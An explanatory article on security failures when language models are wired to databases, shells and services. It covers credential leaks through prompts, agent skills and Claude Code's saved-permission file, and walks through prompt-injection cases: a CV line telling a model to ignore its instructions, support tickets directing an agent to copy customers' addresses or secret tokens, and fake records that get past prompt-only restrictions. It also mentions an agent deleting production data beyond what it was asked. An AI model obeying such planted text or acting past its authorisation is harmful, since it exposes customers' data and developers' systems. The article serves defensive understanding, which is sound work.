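# Security failures of ad-hoc LLM tool integrations: leaked credentials, unchecked shell commands and destroyed production data

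## How a language model gets access to databases, shells and services

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot look up an order, restart a server or send an email. Developers add those abilities by connecting the model to tools, and since 2023 many have done this by hand. They paste a database password where the model can read it, give the model a command line, and write a sentence or two asking it to be careful. These connections have leaked passwords, run commands that strangers wrote, and destroyed production data, the live records a business depends on.

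### One tool call, step by step

The harness is the program around the model that builds its input and carries out its requests. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself and only emits a structured request that other software carries out. If somebody asks an assistant how many orders are waiting to ship, for example, the model can request a database query, which the harness then runs.

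1. The harness builds the context, which is all the text the model can read at that moment. It includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and a description of each available tool.
2. The model produces a tool call, made up of a tool's name and its arguments. Here the tool queries the database, and the argument is a line of SQL, the language of database queries.
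3. The harness takes the SQL out of the request and runs it. To do that it has to log in with some credential, such as a password, an API key or a token.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model, which either requests another tool or writes the answer.

An agent is a model that runs in this loop of choosing an action and reading the result. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers. Shell commands and database queries usually run on the developer's side, so the developer decides which credential each call uses.

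The model doesn't need to read that credential. As Anthropic notes, the model receives a tool's description and output, never the code behind it, so a password can stay in that code. Keeping secrets and untrusted text out of the output is harder, because everything a tool prints enters the model's context, whether it is a row count, a password in an error message or a paragraph written by a stranger.

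### A shop's assistant

In a hypothetical example, the only developer at a small online shop builds an operations assistant in an afternoon. Its harness runs on the shop's server under the developer's own account. Its system prompt ends with a rule never to change production data without asking. Four parts of the assistant matter for security.

| Part | Purpose | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
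| An administrator's connection string in the system prompt (one line holding the production database's address, a user name and a password) | Answering questions about orders | Every customer record, order and price, with the right to read, change or delete them |
| A tool that runs any shell command | Restarting the website, reading logs | Every file and program open to the developer's account, including settings files and cloud keys, and any address on the internet |
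| A maintenance script | Deleting expired orders | Whichever database its settings file names |
| Permission to read support tickets | Drafting replies | Text from anyone who can fill in the shop's contact form |

Together, the parts give the assistant more access than the rows suggest. With the shell, the assistant can open a database connection using the string in its prompt. If the developer deleted that string from the prompt, the assistant could still get it with one more command, by reading the script's settings file.

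### What makes an integration ad hoc

An ad-hoc integration is a connection in which the model, or code that the model controls, uses a raw credential or a shell with no independent check between it and the resource. A check is independent if something outside the model applies a rule that the model's output cannot change. The shop's written rule is not an independent check, because only the model enforces it, and the model is also what might break it. The database's permission checks don't help either, because the login is an administrator account, which passes all of them.

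An integration that uses a standard protocol can still belong to this class. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. A program called an MCP server offers tools that any compatible harness can call. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, after a fourfold rise within the year. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes authorization optional. Servers that communicate with the harness through standard input and output, the usual arrangement on a user's own machine, are to take their credentials from the environment, the named values a program receives when it starts. An earlier revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), had the same rule.

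MCP servers often read their credentials from a plain settings file. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes this practice in the official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and Postgres. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, reported in 2026 that MCP servers' documentation often recommends it. A server that loads an administrator's key from such a file and runs whatever query the model writes is still an ad-hoc integration, even though it uses MCP.

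Nobody has directly measured how common that is. The nearest figures come from a study of more than 5,200 open-source servers by the security vendor Astrix. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on long-lived fixed keys, while 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing limited tokens. The study counted published code, which may not be in use, and a fixed key can still grant only limited access.

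The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also supports connections that fall outside the definition of an ad-hoc integration. In its authorization flow, a remote server can respond to a first request by specifying the scope it requires. A scope is the set of operations and resources that a credential permits, such as reading files. The user approves that scope through a separate authorization server, which issues a token for that MCP server only. If the model later tries to write a file, the MCP server can refuse until the client obtains a token with the wider scope.

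The shop could similarly use a tool that takes an order number and returns a delivery date, through a database account that can read only the deliveries table. The model would choose only the order number. This depends on keeping the scope narrow, because a token that allows every database operation would again give administrator access. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists wildcard scopes among the common mistakes.

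The ad-hoc pattern goes back to the first frameworks for building on language models. In 2023 LangChain, a popular framework, offered components that executed what the model wrote, though these products have changed since. One component did arithmetic by running Python code written by the model. INCIBE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), lists the severity of that flaw as 9.8 out of 10, because an attacker's prompt could make the component run any code. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, confirmed the flaw that year, along with flaws in two other components, one for web services and one for SQL. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested the SQL component on a mock job site running GPT-3.5. Their sample code connects as the database's superuser, with the password in the same line. A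 visitor who asked the chatbot to delete a table, alter another person's record or print out all the users succeeded in each of 30 attempts. The researchers then added restrictions to the prompt, and found wordings that got past those every time as well.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Written restrictions can fail because the model reads them the same way it reads all other text. Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. This is an indirect injection because the applicant never interacts with the system directly.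 In a direct injection, the attacker types into the chat.

The title draws a comparison with an older attack, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Programmers can prevent that attack with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database engine separately, so that the engine can never execute the text. A prompt has no equivalent, because the system prompt, the user's question and the support ticket reach the model as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts the next token from all of them.

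Developers can label the untrusted part or train models to give it less weight, and both make an attack harder. In David C's view, these measures impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one, and he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Models could still resist nearly every attack, but a developer using one cannot know in advance which ticket will carry a successful attack.

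A successful injection into a chatbot produces bad text, which the user can reject. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that an injected agent takes actions with the developer's privileges. David C proposes estimating the worst case by assuming that the attacker has direct access to the tools. By that measure, the shop has given anyone who can fill in the contact form a command line on its server.

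### Whose authority the agent uses

Security engineers had met this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output from a compiler, a program that translates source code. Tymshare's staff had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

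In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the compiler's output was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler gained the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one a given write relied on. Checking for forbidden file names would not have worked, because the list of sensitive files keeps growing and some writes to that directory are legitimate. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, so a user with no right to the billing records could not direct output to them.

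A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of somebody with less. (MCP's security guidance uses the term more narrowly, for a flaw in how some intermediary servers handle a user's consent.) The shop's assistant fits the general description, since its instructions can come from a ticket while its authority comes from the developer. Hardy's repair, rewriting the compiler so that each write specifies the authority behind it, isn't available here because the developer's request and the ticket have already merged inside the model. This is why David C describes LLMs as "inherently confusable". The assistant's authority can still be reduced, however. He cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading the shop's tickets would then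 have the powers of a customer.

Ad-hoc integrations tend to do the opposite, usually without anyone deciding they should. Ambient authority is access that a program has merely because of where it runs, without a grant for the specific task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Many agent frameworks run these scripts directly on the user's machine, where the scripts can read environment variables and cloud-key files and use the network without anyone having authorised a particular credential. The shop's shell tool works the same way. The assistant runs under the developer's account, so it can read the cloud keys even though the developer never chose to share them.

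### Three separate harms

A secret can start to leak without an attacker. On every turn of the loop, the harness sends the system prompt, including the connection string, to the model's provider, and any log of the conversation keeps a copy. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how such a secret spreads through five stages. Whoever finds a copy can log in to the shop's database from anywhere, without using the assistant.

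An outsider can get a command run without a leaked password. For example, a customer might write a ticket about a late parcel and add an instruction to run a command "before replying". If the model complies, the harness runs the command with the developer's access, even if the password never leaves the server.

An assistant can do damage that nobody asked for even when no leak or outsider is involved. For example, the shop's owner tells the assistant to free some disk space, and it finds and runs the maintenance script while the settings file names the production database. This is an overeager action, meaning one that goes beyond what the user authorised during an ordinary task. The deletion of production data at the software company PocketOS was also an overeager action.

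The harms can occur together, as when a ticket induces the assistant to put the connection string in its reply, but they need different defences. Kenney and colleagues, who work for a company with its own credential vault, acknowledge that an agent holding no secret can still carry out an authorised but destructive operation. Likewise, a perfect filter on the shop's tickets would not have affected the owner's request for disk space.

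## How credentials leak from prompts, logs and settings files

A secret such as the connection string in the shop's system prompt passes through several stages before somebody uses it to break in. Kenney and colleagues name five: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence.

### One connection string in five stages

Introduction happens when a reusable secret enters text that the model or its tools can read. The shop's developer put one in a system prompt. Users also paste keys into chats, and developers leave them in source files, notebooks, tool descriptions and MCP server settings.

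An agent can also bring secrets into its context on its own. Many projects keep their passwords in an environment file, usually called .env, next to harmless settings such as a time zone. If the agent opens the file to check the time zone, the passwords enter its context too. Anthropic's sample settings for Claude Code, its coding agent, include rules that stop the agent from reading such files.

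A credential can spread without anyone making another decision. Kenney and colleagues name six places where copies end up, and the shop's credential could reach all of them in a week of ordinary use.

| Where a copy lands | How the shop's connection string could get there |
|---|---|
| Model context | The harness sends the system prompt with every request |
| Conversation history | The harness stores each session so that the developer can reopen it |
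| Execution logs | The shell tool logs every command, including one that logs in to the database |
| Memory and vector stores (databases that an agent searches for relevant notes) | The assistant saves a note on how to reach the database next time |
| Generated code | The model writes a sales-report script with the string in its first lines |
| Error messages | A failed connection produces an error that repeats the string |

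If the developer deletes the string from the prompt, the copies remain in systems built to store and retrieve text. Kenney and colleagues add that it is hard to work out afterwards how far the secret has spread.

A trigger is anything that causes one of those copies to leak. An outsider can plant an instruction in a support ticket or ask the assistant to repeat its system prompt. A malicious tool can return a request for the password. The assistant might also leak the password by mistake, for example by quoting a database error that contains it when explaining a delayed order to a customer.

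In the execution stage, the finder uses the secret, and the damage depends on what it gives access to. The shop's string gives full control of the database, while a cloud key might let the finder run up a computing bill or move on to other systems. In the last stage, persistence, the finder keeps using the secret from another machine long after the conversation has ended, because the database accepts a long-lived password from anyone who has it.

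This is a threat model, and Kenney and colleagues did not measure how many secrets pass through the whole chain. They use it mainly to argue for acting early, because a secret that never enters text the model can read will have no copy in most of the six places. The vault they tested is based on this idea.

Kenney and colleagues discuss one real incident, which supports only part of the chain. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their applications, and advised them to replace their keys. Kenney and colleagues conclude from this that hosted platforms concentrate credentials in one place. They don't infer that the intruder took every secret, and no model leaked any.

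### Agent skills that print their secrets

The study of agent skills by Chen and colleagues provides much better evidence on propagation. On 12 February 2026, they took a snapshot of all 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a marketplace for open-source skills, and randomly selected 17,022 (10%) for close analysis.

The researchers began with static tests, which examine a skill without running it. A keyword search for credentials excluded about half the sample. They then kept a skill if its written instructions discussed handling a secret or resembled an attack, or if its code passed a secret to a function that prints, writes to a file or contacts the network. This left 3,156 candidates.

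The researchers then ran each candidate skill in its own sandbox under Claude Code, with fake credentials planted where real ones would usually be. Each fake credential carried a unique marker so they could tell which skill had leaked it. They ran each skill three times on its advertised task and three times on material containing an injected demand for the key. A skill went to human review if two ordinary runs or one run with an injected demand looked suspicious.

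Three of the researchers compared the behavior of each of the remaining 1,427 skills with its documentation. They judged 907 harmless because these sent credentials only where their stated jobs required. The other 520, or 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 separate issues. Careless developers had written 437 of these skills, and the other 83 were malicious.

Chen and colleagues sorted the issues into ten patterns, four careless and six malicious.

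| Pattern | What happens | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Information exposure (careless) | The skill prints a secret in a log, debugging output or a service's response | 1,007 |
| Hardcoded credentials (careless) | The developer publishes a secret in the code, documentation or settings | 249 |
| Insecure storage (careless) | The skill passes a secret in a command's arguments or a web address | 110 |
| Artifact leakage (careless) | A secret stays behind in shell history, a cache or a temporary file | 5 |
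| Remote exploitation (malicious) | The skill lets an outsider run commands on the machine | 176 |
| Defence evasion (malicious) | The skill disguises its code with an encoding | 116 |
| Credential compromise (malicious) | The skill steals keys or tricks the user into giving them up | 28 |
| Data exfiltration (malicious) | The skill records keystrokes or sends data to an attacker | 12 |
| Resource hijacking (malicious) | The skill mines cryptocurrency | 4 |
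| Persistence (malicious) | The skill keeps a way back in for the attacker | 1 |

Printing accounts for 73.5% of the careless issues and 59% of all issues. Developers have long printed login tokens in scripts to check that the login worked, then forgotten to remove the line. This does little harm when the token appears only on the developer's own screen. When an agent runs the script, however, the token enters the context like any other tool output and can then reach the conversation history and the logs.

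One skill for Google's office software printed both the token that gives access to an account and the token that renews that access. Chen and colleagues confirmed in the sandbox that an injected instruction could extract both tokens. The attacker only has to get the model to repeat something it has already read, and needs no flaw in the code to do so.

The secrets in this pattern belong to whoever runs the skill, whereas a hardcoded credential belongs to the developer who published it, and anyone can read it without running the skill. Chen and colleagues found hardcoded credentials in 107 skills. In 72% of these cases, the project's change history mentioned an AI assistant, so they conclude that coding assistants spread the practice of hardcoding credentials. They give no matching figure for skills without hardcoded credentials, so the 72% may only reflect how often people now use AI assistants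 to write skills.

Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills, or 89.6%, leak during normal execution. But 237 of the careless skills leaked in at most one of their three ordinary runs, and reached the review because they leaked under attack. For those skills, "normal execution" has to include ordinary tasks in which the agent happens to read hostile text.

In other respects the study probably undercounts. Its detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and couldn't trace a secret once the code had copied it into another variable. The sandbox runs used fake credentials, so they show how many skills could leak a secret but not how many users have lost a real one.

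Chen and colleagues reported the affected skills to the SkillsMP marketplace, which removed the malicious ones. Developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, but the same credentials stayed in more than 50 forks. A fork is a complete copy of a project that somebody else keeps under their own account. When the original developer deletes a password, the forks don't change, and their owners may never hear about the leak. Even if an owner copies the fix, the password remains in the project's history.

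### How "don't ask again" saved passwords

In the skills study, secrets leaked through code that developers wrote. Claude Code also saved secrets when users answered a permission prompt. It normally asks before running a shell command, and people who are asked dozens of times a day look for a way to stop the prompts. The leak happened in five steps.

1. The model proposes a command with a secret in it. A developer might have asked for a change to a database, for example, and the command that logs in includes the password.
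2. Claude Code shows the command and asks for permission. One of the answers is "Yes, and don't ask again".
3. If the developer chooses that answer, Claude Code saves a rule in the project's folder, in a file named .claude/settings.local.json. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code creates this file, if the project has none, at the first such approval. Some rules are general patterns, such as one that allows any command for running tests. Others are the exact command, word for word.
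4. Claude Code tries to keep the file private. It adds the file's name to the user's personal ignore list for git, the program that tracks versions of a project, so that git on that computer skips the file.
5. Where that protection doesn't apply, the file becomes part of the project's history and goes to GitHub, a site for sharing code, with the next upload. If the project is public, anyone can read the password.

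GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows both kinds of rule. One allows a test command with any ending. The other contains an entire web request to GitLab's service, including a dummy access token.

The ignore list fails because it stays on one computer. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports three gaps found by Apiiro, an application-security company. The list doesn't cover a copy of the project on another machine, a folder that only later becomes a git project, or a file already committed (recorded in the project's history). A line in the project's own ignore file would be copied with the project, but Claude Code doesn't add one.

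In *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026), the developer Jim Christian describes tidying his settings file in January 2026 and finding credentials in 37 of its saved approvals. Six of the credentials needed replacing at once. He had assumed that the approvals were patterns.

UpGuard, a security company, made the same assumption. It studied the permissions in 18,470 of these files from public GitHub projects and wrote that such files contain no credentials. If the rate that Apiiro later measured also held for that collection, about 200 of the files contained at least one credential.

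The choice of model makes little difference to how the rule is saved, because ordinary software in the harness copies what the user approved. iTnews reports that Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and traced it to Claude Code.

Besides GitHub, credentials can also leak through npm, a public registry where developers publish reusable JavaScript code as packages. Williams (2026), in *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages*, explains that a package published from a project's folder can include the settings file unless the developer has explicitly excluded it.

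### How many secrets got out

Apiiro, GitGuardian and Lakera, which belongs to the security company Check Point, have counted the resulting leaks. All three sell security products. Their figures differ mainly because they looked in different places. The Apiiro figures below come from iTnews, GitGuardian's from Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), and Lakera's from TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026).

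| Count | Where the company looked | What it found | Did the keys work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro, main search | Copies of the file on public GitHub in early November 2026 | 1,379 distinct secrets, in 1,122 of 104,185 files | Apiiro did not test them |
| Apiiro, wider search | The same, plus older versions, shared settings files and saved agent chats | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 projects | Apiiro did not test them |
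| GitGuardian | Uploads to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects | 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them |
| Lakera | About 46,500 npm packages, reported in April 2026 | Credentials in 33 of 428 settings files | TechTalks describes them as live |

Apiiro's main search found a secret in only 1.1% of the files. The risk was much higher for heavy users, because each approval can add another command to the file. IT之家's *官方正在修复：Claude Code 被爆把密码写进项目文件* reports that one in ten files above 8 kilobytes held a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files below 500 bytes.

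More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords and 122 powerful keys for Supabase, a database hosting service. Apiiro also found 43 command-line logins for public servers, some with full administrator rights, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations owned some too. One file held the owner's password for a medical-records database, and another held a database vendor's own cloud key with management rights.

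Apiiro did not try the keys, so its figures give little indication of how many an attacker could have used. One organisation that it notified confirmed that its key had been live. GitGuardian found that about one in six of the credentials it collected still worked when detected. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that in half of the affected projects the secret had been public for at least 217 days.

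GitGuardian's total is more than twenty times Apiiro's main figure because it includes secrets that people uploaded and later removed. Its monthly count of leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell 92% to 959 in October. GitGuardian doesn't know why, and referred the question to Anthropic.

Other agents' files also leak credentials. Apiiro found secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files, notes that one session leaves for the next, and GitHub Copilot's automatic-approval settings. Kenney and colleagues list much the same places, but Apiiro found real passwords in them.

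### What secret scanners miss

Many developers rely on secret scanners, which search files for text that looks like a credential, to prevent this kind of mistake. But two widely used open-source scanners missed many of the settings files in which Apiiro had found a secret. Of the 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Both missed 215, so given these totals, both flagged only 300. A team that ran just one scanner would have missed about 50% of the files with gitleaks or 43% with TruffleHog.

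The scanners recognize credentials by their format. Keys from large providers often begin with a fixed prefix, and others are long random strings that stand out from normal text. But a database password may be an ordinary word that follows the password option in a saved command, and both scanners usually miss it. Their developers could add patterns for the most common commands, though they would need another pattern for each new program that accepts passwords in its own way.

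The true miss rate may be higher than these numbers. Apiiro measured the two scanners against its own list, so passwords that both the scanners and Apiiro missed aren't counted. Apiiro also sells a competing way of finding such problems, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test.

Scanning earlier would help with some secrets. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, recommends in *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* that a scanner separate from the agent check prompts and files before the agent sends them to a model. That could stop a recognisable key before it spreads. Chen and colleagues similarly propose that harnesses strip recognised credentials from printed output. Both proposals depend on recognising the secret, so an ordinary-word password could get past them too.

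Blocking the settings file by name avoids having to recognize the credentials inside it. GitLab describes a rule, available on its paid plans, that rejects any upload adding the file, whatever the file contains. The rule only checks newly added files, so a project that already tracks the file has to remove it first. The rule also doesn't catch passwords in chat transcripts or deployment notes, which a scanner might still detect.

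Attackers use scanners too. In September 2025 Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that moved between npm packages, ran TruffleHog over its victims' files to collect their keys. Such a program would have missed some of the saved passwords for the same reason that defenders did. But an attacker who knows about the settings file doesn't need a scanner, because the file has a fixed name and location on every developer's machine and stores its rules as readable text. A saved password is therefore a risk even if the file never leaves the computer.

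### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets from what it saves, since good tools for that already exist. He said the team was "looking into what we can do to prevent this" and advised everyone to turn on secret scanning, whichever agent they use.

Cherny also argued that users must have created the exposed files by hand and checked them in, because Claude Code adds the file to the ignore list when it creates it. GitGuardian disputes that the files were created by hand. It reviewed about 3,000 of the leaks, and in every one the secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes.

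It is harder to tell whether the user or Claude committed the file. Apiiro traced 1,105 of the affected projects, and in 539 of them a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file. Apiiro takes this to mean Claude often commits the file itself. In those cases the user may well have told Claude to commit the whole project, but that is different from choosing a private file and uploading it by hand.

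Cherny also recommended switching from permission rules to auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) handles routine permission questions. Auto mode is now the default. It should reduce the number of commands that users approve permanently, and might account for part of the fall that GitGuardian measured. But it still asks about sensitive commands, and the answer could save a secret in the same way, as Cherny acknowledged when a reader pointed it out.

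He said the team would prototype two changes: making auto mode catch such commands and building basic secret scanning into Claude Code. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) described the built-in scanning as still under consideration on 10 November. If it detects secrets by their format, as gitleaks and TruffleHog do, it will probably miss many of the same database passwords. A harness could avoid this problem by never saving exact commands, but it would then have to ask more often or approve broader patterns.

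A user had filed a bug report with Anthropic more than a year earlier, on 11 August 2025. An automated program closed it the following January after 60 days without activity. Apiiro counted three further reports and found no reply from Anthropic to any of them.

### Deleting the file or replacing the key

Deleting a public settings file that contains a password, probably a developer's first response, removes only the most visible copy. Git keeps every earlier version of a project, so the password remains in the history and in every fork and downloaded copy. Apiiro identified 211 public duplicates of affected projects. GitLab adds that hundreds more secrets survived only in history, in files their owners had already deleted.

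Some copies are outside git. GitGuardian found 613 of these secrets in public images on Docker Hub, a site where developers share software packaged with everything it needs to run. One token for Cloudflare, a web services company, was in 559 versions of one image. Claude Code automatically keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files on the developer's machine, according to Anthropic's documentation.

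Apiiro therefore advises rotating first and cleaning up afterwards. Rotating a credential means issuing a new one and cancelling the old one. Once the shop's developer changes the database password, every copy of the old connection string stops working, including copies nobody has found. Of the two repairs, only rotation ends persistence, the last of Kenney and colleagues' stages.

Developers often delete a leaked secret without cancelling the key. In November 2025, the security company Flare scanned Docker Hub for leaked secrets of every kind, not just those from coding agents, and found them in 10,456 images. Techzine's *Docker Hub contains treasure trove of 10,000+ images with exposed secrets* reports that about a quarter of the developers removed the secret from the image within two days, while 75% failed to cancel or replace the key. Anyone who had already downloaded one of those images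 could keep using the key.

Rotating the password doesn't undo what a finder did while the old one worked. Anyone who copied the shop's customer records still has them, and with administrator rights they could have created a second account that the new password doesn't block. The developer would have to check the database's logs and user list for signs of either.

The new password can leak the same way the old one did if the developer pastes it back into the system prompt or permanently approves another command that contains it. Apiiro advises keeping the secret in an environment variable and writing only the variable's name in commands, so that a saved rule contains the name instead of the password.

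## How outsiders' text reaches a database through the model

The shop's customers have no login to its database, but the assistant does. Anyone whose text can influence the SQL the assistant runs can therefore use that login without learning the password.

### From a question to a query

The LangChain chatbot that Pedro and colleagues attacked in 2023 called the model twice for each question. LangChain first sent the model a prompt containing the question and a description of the database's tables, and the model wrote a SQL query. LangChain stopped the model there because it would otherwise have invented the results. LangChain then ran the query, added the real results to the prompt and called the model again for an answer in plain English. A more flexible version, the SQL agent, could run several queries in a row and use each result to write the next.

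Before running a query, the database engine checks whether the connection has permission for it. Every connection logs in under a database role, a named set of permissions that lists which tables it may read or change. The engine has no information about who asked the question or why the model wrote the query. If the shop's owner and a stranger use the same assistant, their queries arrive under the same role, so the engine treats them alike. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch between a shared account and the person using it among the main risks of AI systems that analyse databases.

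An outsider can exploit the assistant's role by asking for forbidden data, by leaving text in the database for the assistant to read later, or by getting the model to give a tool a value that changes the tool's SQL. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) points out that the model usually passes the attacker's influence to a component that accepts the model's output without checking it, rather than creating the underlying weakness itself.

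### Asking for forbidden data

Pedro and colleagues published the first study of these attacks, in which they tried to restrict the chatbot through its prompt. They told the model to run only SELECT, the SQL command for reading data, and to reply to anything else with the word "REFUSE". The model refused an order to delete a table, even when the order began by telling it to ignore its instructions. But it complied when the message also included a fake record showing that the same command had already succeeded.

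The researchers also gave the model the logged-in user's number and told it never to return anyone else's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a row belonging to both users, which returned nothing. When user 1 claimed to be user 2, the model returned the address, because the user's identity was stated only in the prompt and the attacker could add text to it.

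Both restrictions failed on all seven models in the study, although getting past them on GPT-4 took more elaborate messages. Those models are now long out of date, but Fei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, without an attacker, in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*. They took 3,160 questions about 53 databases from three existing benchmarks and invented job roles for each database, such as sales analyst. The prompt listed what the role could access, and the model had to write a permitted query or refuse. The table shows how often some of the models broke the rules.

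| Model | Spider (simplest databases) | BIRD | LiveSQLBench (most complex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B, a small model specialised in SQL | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

Many of these violations would not have exposed anything. On BIRD, GPT-5-mini broke the rules in 12.7% of cases, but in almost two-thirds of those it used only permitted columns to answer a question it should have refused. It tried to use a real forbidden column in about 4.5% of all cases.

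When the forbidden tables were left out of the prompt, four of the five models in this test broke the rules less often, but each still did so in at least 29% of cases. GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose to 26.8%, and it tried to use real forbidden columns about twice as often as before, even though it now had to guess their names.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better, but even 1% would be a high failure rate for a rule about who can read customer records. A database role without access to those columns would have blocked every query that used them. Fei and colleagues don't suggest replacing database permissions with a model.

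### An instruction in a support ticket

Someone other than the assistant's user can write the malicious text. Suppose the shop's website lets customers see the messages on their own tickets and stores those messages in the same database as its other data.

1. A customer submits a ticket about a late parcel. Below the complaint is an instruction for any AI assistant to add other customers' addresses to the ticket.
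2. The contact form saves the ticket with a parameterised query, so the database stores the instruction as ordinary text and nothing happens.
3. The next day, the owner asks the assistant to summarise the new tickets. The assistant runs a harmless SELECT query, and the instruction enters its context with the results.
4. The model follows the instruction and writes a query that reads the customer table. The engine allows it because the connection has an administrator's role.
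5. The model writes another query, which adds the addresses to the ticket as a new message.
6. The customer reloads the page and reads them.

The contact form worked correctly here, and the database permitted every query. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on controlling data flow between databases and agents, explains that protecting the form isn't enough because the protections that work on a SQL parser don't carry over to a model. Text that was harmless in the database can therefore become an instruction when the assistant reads it.

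If the model followed the ticket's instructions, the result would depend heavily on the database role. The table below compares the possible results under different roles.

| What the assistant's role permits | What the instruction can obtain | Can the model add it to the ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (administrator) | Any row in the database | Yes |
| Reading every table | Any row in the database | No, but it can put the rows in a drafted reply |
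| Reading the ticket table only | Other customers' tickets | No, but it can put them in a drafted reply |
| Reading this customer's tickets only | Nothing that the customer couldn't already see | No |

If the role can read only the ticket table, the query for addresses returns a permission error, however convincing the ticket was. Other customers' tickets are still exposed, and they often contain addresses and phone numbers. Protecting them requires permissions that limit which rows of the table the role can read.

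These limits would do little to protect the shop as its developer built it, because the assistant could still use the shell to log in to the database with the administrator's connection string.

Even the narrowest database role doesn't guarantee a truthful answer. Pedro and colleagues stored a job advert on their mock job site with an instruction to say that there were no jobs. When another user asked about vacancies, the simple chatbot gave the false answer every time and the SQL agent did so in 60% of attempts. Database permissions didn't block the attack because the chatbot was allowed to read the advert.

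### Row-level security and the Supabase demonstration

Ordinary table permissions cover every row in a table. Row-level security adds rules about which rows a particular user may see or change, and the database applies them to each query. If the shop lets customers see only tickets with their own customer number, a query for all tickets returns just that customer's. The number has to come from the website's login system, because a customer could get the model to supply someone else's.

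Pedro and colleagues achieved a similar effect outside the database with a program that rewrote each of the model's queries to run only on the current user's rows. This stopped the user who claimed to be somebody else, and added about two milliseconds per query.

Some roles skip row-level security because maintenance jobs and administrators need to work with every row. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, warns that superuser roles do this in PostgreSQL (or Postgres), a widely used database engine. Supabase has such a role, service_role, intended for trusted server code. An agent with the service-role key can read every row, however carefully the developer has written the access rules.

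The security company General Analysis demonstrated the consequences in mid-2025 under the headline "Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database". Its researchers built a mock customer-support system on Supabase with row-level security turned on. According to Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, the system stored support tickets and their messages in two tables. The database also held secret tokens for connecting to other services.

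An attacker submitted a ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. A developer then used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to look at the tickets through Supabase's MCP server. The agent was using service_role, so row-level security didn't apply to it. It read secret tokens and wrote them into the ticket, where the attacker could see them. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* calls writing the tokens into the ticket the worst step.

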